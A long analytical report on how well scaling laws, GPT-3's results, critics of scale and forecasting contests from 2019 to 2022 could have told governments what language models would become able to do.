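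One of the plan's main proposals was an Open Knowledge Network, a huge public database of facts about people, places and things and the relations between them. Google's private version reportedly held 70 billion statements about a billion items. The consortium thought that AI systems needed extensive knowledge of the world and that researchers outside the big companies could not afford to assemble it. GPT-2's results were an early hint that models could instead learn this knowledge from raw text. But GPT-2 answered only one factual question in 25 correctly, so the evidence in 2019 favored funding the database.

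Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), took the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay he posted on his website in March 2019. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their machines, which helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. In his account, the breakthrough comes from general methods, search and learning, that keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

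The two sides drew opposite lessons from the history of speech recognition. The Computing Research Association cited it as proof that there is "no silver bullet", since the technology had taken four decades of patient research, mostly in universities. Sutton concluded that statistical methods with more computation had beaten systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton was right about the direction language research would take. But his essay gave no dates, and its argument supported building a giant game-playing system as much as a giant language model. It also said little about the human ingenuity that general methods need, since somebody had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it up. A ministry choosing between the essay and the profession's collective plan could reasonably have followed the plan.

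The disagreement had limited implications for spending, because the consortium also wrote that progress in AI depended on computing power and massive datasets, and it asked for shared facilities to give universities both. A government could have followed the plan's advice by buying the computers first and leaving the knowledge network for later, and its researchers could have trained language models on those computers.

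## 2020: the scaling-law papers and GPT-3

The four versions of GPT-2 had shown that larger language models did better, but anyone who wanted to know how well a much larger one would do had to extend the trend by eye. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published formulas for that trend, which let readers estimate how much a language model's predictions would improve with more computing power. In May, the company described GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, which it had built partly because of those formulas. The formulas were of limited use to governments because they did not cover what a model would be able to do.

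### Three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes to predict web text and measured each one's loss on pages left out of its training data. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

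The text was an enlarged version of the collection used to train GPT-2, with 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The researchers also compared deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones and found that shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, which has 48 layers.

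The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute. Each law has the form *L* = (*X*₀/*X*)ᵅ, where *L* is the loss, *X* is the quantity, and *X*₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. A law holds only while the other quantities are plentiful, since a huge model trained on little text soon stops improving.

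| Quantity increased | Exponent α | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | About 9,000 times |
| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | About 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | About 1 million times |

The compute law matters most for forecasting because money buys compute. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Increasing it a thousandfold applies that reduction three times, for a total fall of 29%. The exponent is smaller than the other two because extra compute has to be divided between a larger model and more training text.

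By the formula, a model trained with one petaflop/s-day of compute should have a perplexity of about 14, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls to 11 with ten petaflop/s-days and to between 6 and 7 with a thousand. A finance ministry could fairly have called this a poor return on a thousandfold increase in spending. Kaplan and colleagues themselves pointed out the diminishing returns.

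The compute law was remarkably regular, holding over a hundred-millionfold range with no sign of bending at the top. Baidu's researchers had found similar curves for data in 2017, but a laboratory could now also calculate how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger, train it on only about twice as much text, and end training well before the model stopped improving.

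"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offers no theory to explain its scaling laws, and states that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. The trend also had to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Two of the laws contradicted each other. If developers followed the recommended recipe, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for that amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came close to it four months later. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. An attentive reader in May 2020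 therefore had a specific reason to think the trend might break within the next model or two.

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 the OpenAI group extended the laws beyond language in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The group trained Transformers on small web images, video clips, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The losses followed the same kind of curve with a constant added, *L* = *L*∞ + (*X*₀/*X*)ᵅ. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model, because part of any picture is unpredictable. Ten times the compute removed about a fifth of the loss above *L*∞ for images 32 pixels square, more than a quarter for video, and about a third for mathematics.

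"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" was early evidence that pre-trained models would spread beyond language, ten months before the Stanford report introduced the term "foundation models". One network design handled every kind of data tested with only small adjustments. The best way to divide a computing budget between model size and data was also nearly the same for each, which the researchers had not expected.

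"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" also tested whether a lower loss made a model more useful. Researchers fine-tuned image-generating models to name the object in a picture. Larger pre-trained models made fewer mistakes, and the error rate kept falling along a power law even after the loss on generating images had almost reached its floor. So a small improvement in loss could still bring a substantial improvement at a task.

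Another of their measurements would have misled a forecaster. Henighan and colleagues estimated how much of the information in a caption their models used when drawing the picture. The largest model used about 10%, and the trend implied that reaching 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters. Someone who read this in October 2020 might have concluded that drawing from written descriptions was a long way off, but OpenAI presented DALL·E, which did that, in January 2021. The trend may have been sound, but the share of caption information used seems to have been a poor guide to whether people would like the pictures.

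### What GPT-3 was and how it did

GPT-3 was the first large test of the scaling laws outside the range in which OpenAI had measured them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but enlarged it to 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. That was ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that used all of them on every token. Most of the training text came from a crawl of the web, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They added books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit.

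They wanted to do away with fine-tuning, which needed thousands of labelled examples for each task, when a person usually needs an instruction or a couple of examples. GPT-2 could already pick up a task from its prompt, but did so badly. Since loss improved smoothly with size, they reasoned that this ability might improve too, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of that idea. Bommasani and colleagues later wrote that GPT-3's makers had not expected it to learn from prompts, which is hard to square with this account. (A paper written after an experiment is admittedly weak proof of what its authors thought beforehand.)

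For the few-shot tests, the OpenAI team usually put between 10 and 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by one unsolved case. For a word puzzle the examples might be lines such as "criroptuon = corruption", followed by a new scrambled word and an equals sign. Prompts of this kind greatly improved on GPT-2's scores:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
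| Last word of a passage | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Reading comprehension, out of 100 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Perplexity on newspaper text | 35.8 | 20.5 | Not tested |

On another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with examples in its prompt, beating a system that was fine-tuned for the task and could look up answers in 21 million documents. These scores weakened the case for the public database of facts that the Computing Research Association had proposed the year before.

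Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve through another hundredfold increase in compute. Average accuracy over 42 tests rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples, so the larger models were also better at learning from a prompt.

Other researchers had recently argued that enlarging models by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They cited the last-word test, on which doubling model size to 17 billion parameters had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 beat the 17-billion-parameter model by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. This was a fair test of the two forecasts, and the one based on the scaling trend proved correct.

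Some of the questions used to test GPT-3 also appeared on the web pages it had trained on, and a programming error had stopped the team from removing them all. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the researchers rescored it on only the questions that were certainly not in its training data. Most results barely changed.

### Arithmetic

Most of GPT-3's abilities grew fairly steadily across the eight model sizes, but arithmetic did not. Brown and colleagues tested the models on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, written in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 problems of each kind. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time and got harder problems wrong more than 90% of the time. The full model got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions, but only about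 a quarter of four-digit problems.

The team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memorization could not explain the results. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. Nobody had set out to teach it to add, and someone who had seen only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect a larger one to do so.

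### The weaknesses and the release

Brown and colleagues openly described GPT-3's weaknesses. Over long passages it repeated itself, became incoherent and contradicted itself. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it scored far below the best fine-tuned systems on English exams for schoolchildren. It was also expensive and inconvenient to run.

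"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, also said in its limitations section that scaling up prediction alone was likely to reach a limit, and that useful systems such as virtual assistants might need to pursue goals as well as predict words. The remedies it listed included learning from people's judgements and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, both of which OpenAI later used to turn a model of this family into ChatGPT. A reader of that section could therefore have learned what a chatbot still needed, but not how soon someone would supply it.

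In June 2020 OpenAI announced a commercial service that let selected companies and researchers send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI had eventually released the GPT-2 model, but it did not release GPT-3. In July MIT Technology Review called GPT-3 "shockingly good" and "completely mindless" in a headline, and in September The Guardian printed an essay that its editors had assembled from eight of the model's attempts. An official who read newspapers would have heard of GPT-3, though much of the coverage was about how human its writing seemed.

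Officials could have learned more about the problems of regulating such a model from an early product, AI Dungeon. This fantasy game ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for role-playing, but players found that with the right prompts they could steer it onto any subject, so in effect they had access to all of GPT-3. A regulator who classified products by their purpose would have treated it only as a game.

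### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of abilities

OpenAI could use the scaling laws to predict GPT-3's loss, but no one could have used them to predict that it would add three-digit numbers. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this gap in January 2020, before GPT-3 existed. They wrote that smooth improvements in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as an economy's growth rate can be smooth for decades without showing which inventions are behind the growth.

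The fullest treatment of the problem is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published in February 2022, just after the cut-off, though its main examples date from 2020 and 2021. Ganguli, Hernandez and their colleagues worked at Anthropic, and several of them had earlier worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI. They compared a model's loss to a season's average temperature and a specific ability to the weather on a given day. The loss averages performance over billions of predictions, and only a tiny part of them involve arithmetic, so a model can get much better at arithmetic without a visible change in the average.

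They gave two more examples of sudden gains. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would have scored 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters, but 60% at 280 billion. The share of working programs written by a Google model hardly changed as the model grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then rose from 6% to 13% when it grew to 138 billion.

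Ganguli and colleagues also showed that a model can have an ability nobody has looked for, which tests of known abilities would miss. They took records of defendants in a Florida county and asked language models whether each person would offend again. Nobody had trained the models for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial tool built for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model was more than twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants as for white ones, a wider gap than COMPAS showed.

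Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later disputed that abilities appear suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The arithmetic tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the models improved smoothly with size.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. As *p* rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of correct answers rises from under 1% to 8% to 80%. Those are GPT-3's actual scores for three-digit addition: under 1% for the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at full size.

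Evidence for the smooth view was already public in October 2020. Henighan and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models for 6 times 4 and recorded the probability each one gave to different numbers. The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The probability of the right answer rose gradually with model size.

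So Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about arithmetic, and a developer who tracks these probabilities may see an ability coming. But the developer has to choose the ability in advance and needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which a ministry did not have. Governments have to prepare for when a model becomes useful, and this model became useful for addition suddenly, even if it had been improving gradually, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

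### What a non-specialist could have read from this

Officials could have understood the trend without following the mathematics. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, published in March, explained GPT-3 in two plain paragraphs. It showed average accuracy climbing with model size and said that the increase in scale "leads to surprising behavior". A month earlier, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) had summarised a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3, though experts in general disagreed about how far it would go.

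Some of GPT-3's results were also easy for non-specialists to understand. Brown and colleagues had it write articles to match the headlines of 25 news stories, then asked about 80 Americans to tell its articles from the real ones. The readers were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 76% for articles by the smallest version of the model. GPT-3 also correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which the average applicant had scored 57%.

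By early 2021, a careful generalist could have concluded that bigger models would very probably keep getting better at predicting text, and would get better at many tasks as a result. They could also have seen that a single model already did work that governments had expected to need dozens of separate systems. A medium-sized country could have afforded its own model, if it had been able to hire the engineers. Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost several million dollars to train, while governments had together spent about $5 billion on the Large Hadron Collider.

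The same generalist could not have learned which abilities would come next, or in which year. The papers also gave no reason to expect hundreds of millions of users. Getting good answers from GPT-3 took some skill, because the user had to write a prompt that made the desired answer its natural continuation. There were also serious technical reasons for doubt, since the scaling laws contradicted each other and GPT-3's makers themselves thought that prediction alone would reach a limit.

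Companies responded quickly. In Ganguli and colleagues' timeline, announcements of models with more than 100 billion parameters begin to cluster about a year after GPT-3, from Huawei, Baidu and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of these firms may have wanted prestige as much as profit, but by the end of 2021, people in at least five countries had staked large sums on papers that any ministry could have read. The governments of South Korea and Israel could each have found an expert at home who took the trend seriously.

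### Corrections to the laws

Most of these companies also copied the mistake of increasing model size faster than training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the advice to do so led to models like GPT-3. By early 2022 the largest models had grown to 530 billion parameters, while the amount of training text had stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text.

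| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three larger models on a wide range of tests. In the exam on which Gopher had scored 60%, it scored 67.5%.

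Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the error to a technical setting. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model's parameters during training, and the result is best if the shrinking ends when the text does. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, whatever the length of the text. The shorter runs therefore gave worse results than they could have, which distorted the comparison between model size and amount of data. Many of the models Kaplan's group trained were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

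Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes. Their third method for estimating the best balance between parameters and training tokens was to fit a formula for loss, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens and *E* the loss that no model can avoid. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate this method from partly reconstructed data and found that the published fit was inaccurate and its margins of error implausibly narrow. However, the corrected fit agreed better than the original with increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

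The correction appeared in March 2022, so governments can't be blamed for not knowing it before then. Someone relying on the 2020 laws would have correctly expected more compute to lower the loss, but would have misjudged how to use that compute and underestimated the performance a given budget could achieve. A rule or purchasing plan based on parameter counts would have become outdated, because the smaller model, Chinchilla, was now the better one. Chinchilla also cost less to run, which made it easier to offer such models to large numbers of people.

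The laws also had a larger limitation that refitting could not remove, because they describe what happens when developers add compute, data and parameters without changing their methods. Those methods have improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the 2020 curves would have given an official a reasonable estimate of what more spending could achieve with the methods of 2020, but not of how much the methods would improve.

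## 2020 and 2021: what experts and forecasters expected

GPT-3 and the scaling laws did not establish how far the trend would continue or what the next models would be able to do, so officials would have had to ask experts or forecasters. In 2020 and 2021, a small group, mostly employees of AI companies and people who wrote about AI online, expected larger models to keep gaining abilities. Most academics who worked on language doubted this or thought building larger models was a bad goal. Many forecasts from those years can now be checked. The small group predicted abilities better than most experts did, but was no better at predicting their effects on society.

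### The case for scale

The best-known argument for scale came from the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen. His web essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, posted in 2020 and revised since, proposed that intelligence needs only simple networks and simple learning rules, given enough computing power and varied data. If so, many of the clever designs researchers work on are substitutes for scale.

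Gwern also suggested how size could produce new skills, which the scaling laws did not explain. A network in training first finds shortcuts, such as memorising sums. If the training text is small, the shortcuts work well enough that the network learns nothing better. But the web contains far more sums than a network can memorise efficiently. Eventually a general method of adding takes up less room than a list of answers and predicts the text better, so the network learns the method. Gwern thought that GPT-3 had learned to pick up tasks from a prompt for a similar reason, after seeing huge numbers of slightly different tasks. He admitted that researchers were still arguing about all of this.

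GPT-3 had used only about twice the computing power that OpenAI estimated for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Gwern reckoned that a model with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and cost $10 million to $100 million. Although that was a large sum for a laboratory, a government could easily afford it.

Even Gwern had been unsure before GPT-3, because the large models that other companies had built made him think that the gains from scale were starting to shrink. GPT-3 surprised him, but he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race. Within about a year, companies in several countries were announcing models of GPT-3's size. A ministry that followed Gwern would have expected capable models but underestimated the number of competitors.

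It would also have had trouble defending its source, a pseudonymous web page that called AI researchers' forecasts "an emperor sans garments". AI researchers were also dismissive of GPT-3. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains in test scores. He is not a neutral observer, but a survey of language researchers that year suggests that his account of the mood was roughly right.

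### The case against scale

In July 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which won an award at their field's main conference. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language, such as a speaker's intentions, and text supplies only the words.

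In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without ever having seen the things the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give any useful help.

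Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear scenario, and its replies were no help. They also asked it to complete "three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any pure language model would fail too. They had written the paper before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with a perfect score on two-digit addition. That result does not refute their account of meaning. But officials need to know what a system will do, and the paper's prediction about arithmetic had already proved wrong by the time of the conference.

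The psychologist Gary Marcus argued more from examples than from theory. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3's mistakes in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and knowledge of the world. He and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, which mattered to anyone planning to use it in a hospital. Their examples were a poorer guide to the next model, because a list of one model's failures does not show which of them a larger model will avoid, just as GPT-2's many failures had not shown which ones GPT-3 would avoid.

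Some people who knew the scaling papers very well and had thought hard about the question still underestimated larger models. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, posted in November 2021, the blogger nostalgebraist expected people to make "wonderful new things" with larger models but did not expect the models to be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Nostalgebraist thought they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that this would have little effect. About seven months later, a Google model solved half of a set of competition mathematics problems.

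*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues in March 2021, questioned whether scaling was worth doing, without forecasting that it would stop working. Its concerns were the energy used, the unchecked prejudices in web text, and the likelihood that readers would find meaning and authority in fluent text that had neither. It urged developers to weigh these problems before starting and to choose and document their training data. Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, after managers had asked her to withdraw the paper, brought the subject into newspapers before publication.

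I think "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" would have prepared a government better than most of the optimistic papers. Bender and Gebru assumed that companies would keep building large language models and putting them into products, and they described problems that regulators would then face. A ministry could have started work on training data and disclosure in 2021 without deciding whether the models understood anything.

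### What officials were handed

American defence officials could read a much gloomier forecast in October 2020. Andy Ilachinski wrote it for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, under a government contract. Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Themes, Issues, and Narratives*, warned that deep learning might already have entered an era of diminishing returns. He quoted Marcus on the "growing realization that current techniques can only carry us so far", but he relied mainly on a series of reviews in which researchers had retested recent methods against older ones:

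- Of 26 methods for forecasting monthly figures, the seven most accurate were basic statistics.
- Simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural recommendation systems that reviewers managed to reproduce.
- The best results in one branch of search-engine research dated from 2009.
- Reviewers compared 81 ways of shrinking a neural network and found no clear improvement over ten years.
- A network design from 1997, properly trained, did as well as designs 20 years younger.

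He added a study of more than 1,000 papers in five fields, including translation and question answering. In all five, small improvements had required large increases in computing power. Cutting the error rate on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing power, even on the most optimistic assumptions.

These findings were sound, but most of them showed that new designs had often failed to beat old ones. Gwern would have agreed, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that a network's shape hardly affected its loss. Someone who believed in scale could have read Ilachinski's list as evidence that researchers should stop inventing architectures and buy more chips.

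The study of computing costs found the same diminishing returns as the scaling laws. Its pessimistic forecast for ImageNet held up well, since the best systems of 2022 still got about 9% of the pictures wrong. But a small fall in error on a fixed test doesn't rule out a new ability, as GPT-3's arithmetic had shown.

Ilachinski did report some contrary evidence from OpenAI, which had calculated that the computing power needed to match the best image-recognition system of 2012 was halving every 16 months. But his list of ten AI "hits" since 2017 included neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3, and five of the ten were programs that played games.

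He also had evidence from the pandemic. Medical reviewers had examined 145 machine-learning models for diagnosing covid or predicting its course, and recommended none of them for use. An official in 2020 would probably have found this more persuasive than any scaling curve. Ilachinski expected the Pentagon to move towards using existing methods, which were "good enough". That was reasonable advice for a military buyer, but it gave nobody a reason to monitor language models.

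The second widely available assessment came out in September 2021 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* put language first among the fields it covered and described a "major leap" in five years. The panel named GPT and BERT, and reported that several such models could write news stories, poems and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. It listed writing aids and chatbots among the models' existing uses.

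An official who read that far would have learned that language models mattered. But a few sentences later the panel wrote that the models showed no deep understanding of the texts they processed, "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications", and that part of the skill in using them was finding uses where incomplete mastery still had value. This was a fair description of 2021. But the panel did not mention that the models had been improving along a trend that researchers had measured, and a reader could easily have taken the limits as permanent. The panel had reason to be careful, since it also had to report that the optimistic predictions of 2016 about self-driving cars had failed.

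### The forecasting contest of 2021

Arguments about understanding are hard to score because each side can later say it meant something else. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning research group at Berkeley, avoided this problem by paying people for numerical forecasts. In August 2021, his group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where experienced forecasters earn money for accurate predictions (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Forecasters had until the end of September to enter.

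The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability for every range of scores. Each test had a prize fund of $5,000, and the payment rule rewarded forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believed.

MATH and MMLU are the important tests here. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tests are adversarial CIFAR-10, in which the system has to recognise small pictures altered to fool it, and Something Something v2, in which it has to recognise actions in video clips.

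| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | About 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Video clips | Not given here | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered pictures | Not given here | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The crowd had considered scores as high as the actual results on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. It had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025. A model passed the MMLU forecast earlier than the table suggests. DeepMind published Gopher's score of 60% in December 2021, six months before the forecast's date and before the cut-off for what governments could have known.

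These forecasts are the clearest evidence of what people could have foreseen, because they leave little room for hindsight. Steinhardt set the questions and dates in advance, and the forecasters recorded probabilities and could lose money by being careless or cautious. GPT-3 and its scores at eight model sizes had been public for more than a year. The forecasters still expected the score on the MATH benchmark to rise by about six percentage points, but it rose by 43.

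Steinhardt addressed most of the objections. One was that Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own entries, later estimated a 40% chance that a freer format would have brought the MMLU score inside his range, but he was about 90% sure that it would have made no difference for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026 using software without such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by that year.

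Chance also affected how far off the crowd's 2022 MATH forecast looked, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, that forecast would have looked much better, though the delay would not have helped the MMLU forecast.

Steinhardt thought AI researchers would have done worse than professional forecasters, although nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions. He was startled in 2021 that the crowd forecast was 50% on MATH by 2025. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any existing system. Steinhardt (2023) repeated in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the experts he had talked to, himself included, had underestimated progress.

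The paper that introduced the MATH test in March 2021 gave forecasters a reason to be pessimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. They calculated that if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹².

Google's model, Minerva, had 540 billion parameters, so size alone did not explain its score. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its working before answering, and it tried each problem many times and gave the most common answer. With a single attempt per problem it scored about 34%, still far above the forecast. Nobody could have predicted these results by extending the curve in the MATH paper, because the methods changed. But a forecaster could have allowed for better methods, without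 knowing what they would be, and given high scores a higher probability. There had been little work on MATH at the time, and early efforts on a new test often leave easy improvements still to be made.

In 2021, though, it was reasonable to be wary of forecasts of fast progress. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable foundation that funds work on AI risk, a review that July of 64 settled questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected too much progress. An official who checked this record before relying on such forecasts would have lowered them, and so underestimated progress even more.

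### What language researchers believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Of the 480 respondents, 327 had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in roughly the previous three years.

One survey statement was that scaling up existing techniques with the computing power and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would, so they overestimated how common the view was.

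The statement is strong enough that a person could reject it and still expect scaling to bring large advances, so the 17% figure does not mean that the other 83% expected a stall. About half of the respondents accepted that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, which is roughly what Bender and Koller had denied. And 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of these researchers therefore took the prospect of a great upheaval seriously, but most did not think that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve their own field's problems.

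This matters for how a ministry consults experts. An official who asked a professor in 2021 what they personally thought would most likely have heard doubts about scale. One who asked what the field thought might have heard that it was full of believers in scale, and might have dismissed them as following a fashion. The survey came after the cut-off, when researchers had had another year to be persuaded by GPT-3's successors, so the share of believers in 2021 was, if anything, lower.

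### Forecasts made in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the exercise on a larger scale between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease and some of them superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events in general. They discussed their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. In 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

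| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Minerva result was public for most of the tournament, so the participants had already seen one forecast of this kind fail. They adjusted their forecasts, but not by enough. The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row, but still gave three of the four outcomes at most a one-in-four chance.

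The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. Their error was therefore not a general distrust of technology, and they seem to have misjudged AI specifically.

Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which such a formula predicts well. For AI, the forecast depends on which trend a person extends. Based on how MATH scores rose with model size, much higher scores would require a model with 10³⁵ parameters. But language models' general abilities had grown enough in the two years from GPT to GPT-2 to GPT-3 to suggest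 that something very capable would arrive quite soon.

A government also could not have used track records to decide which advisers to believe about the long-term risks. In the tournament, people who were accurate on the short-term questions did not tend toward any particular view of those risks.

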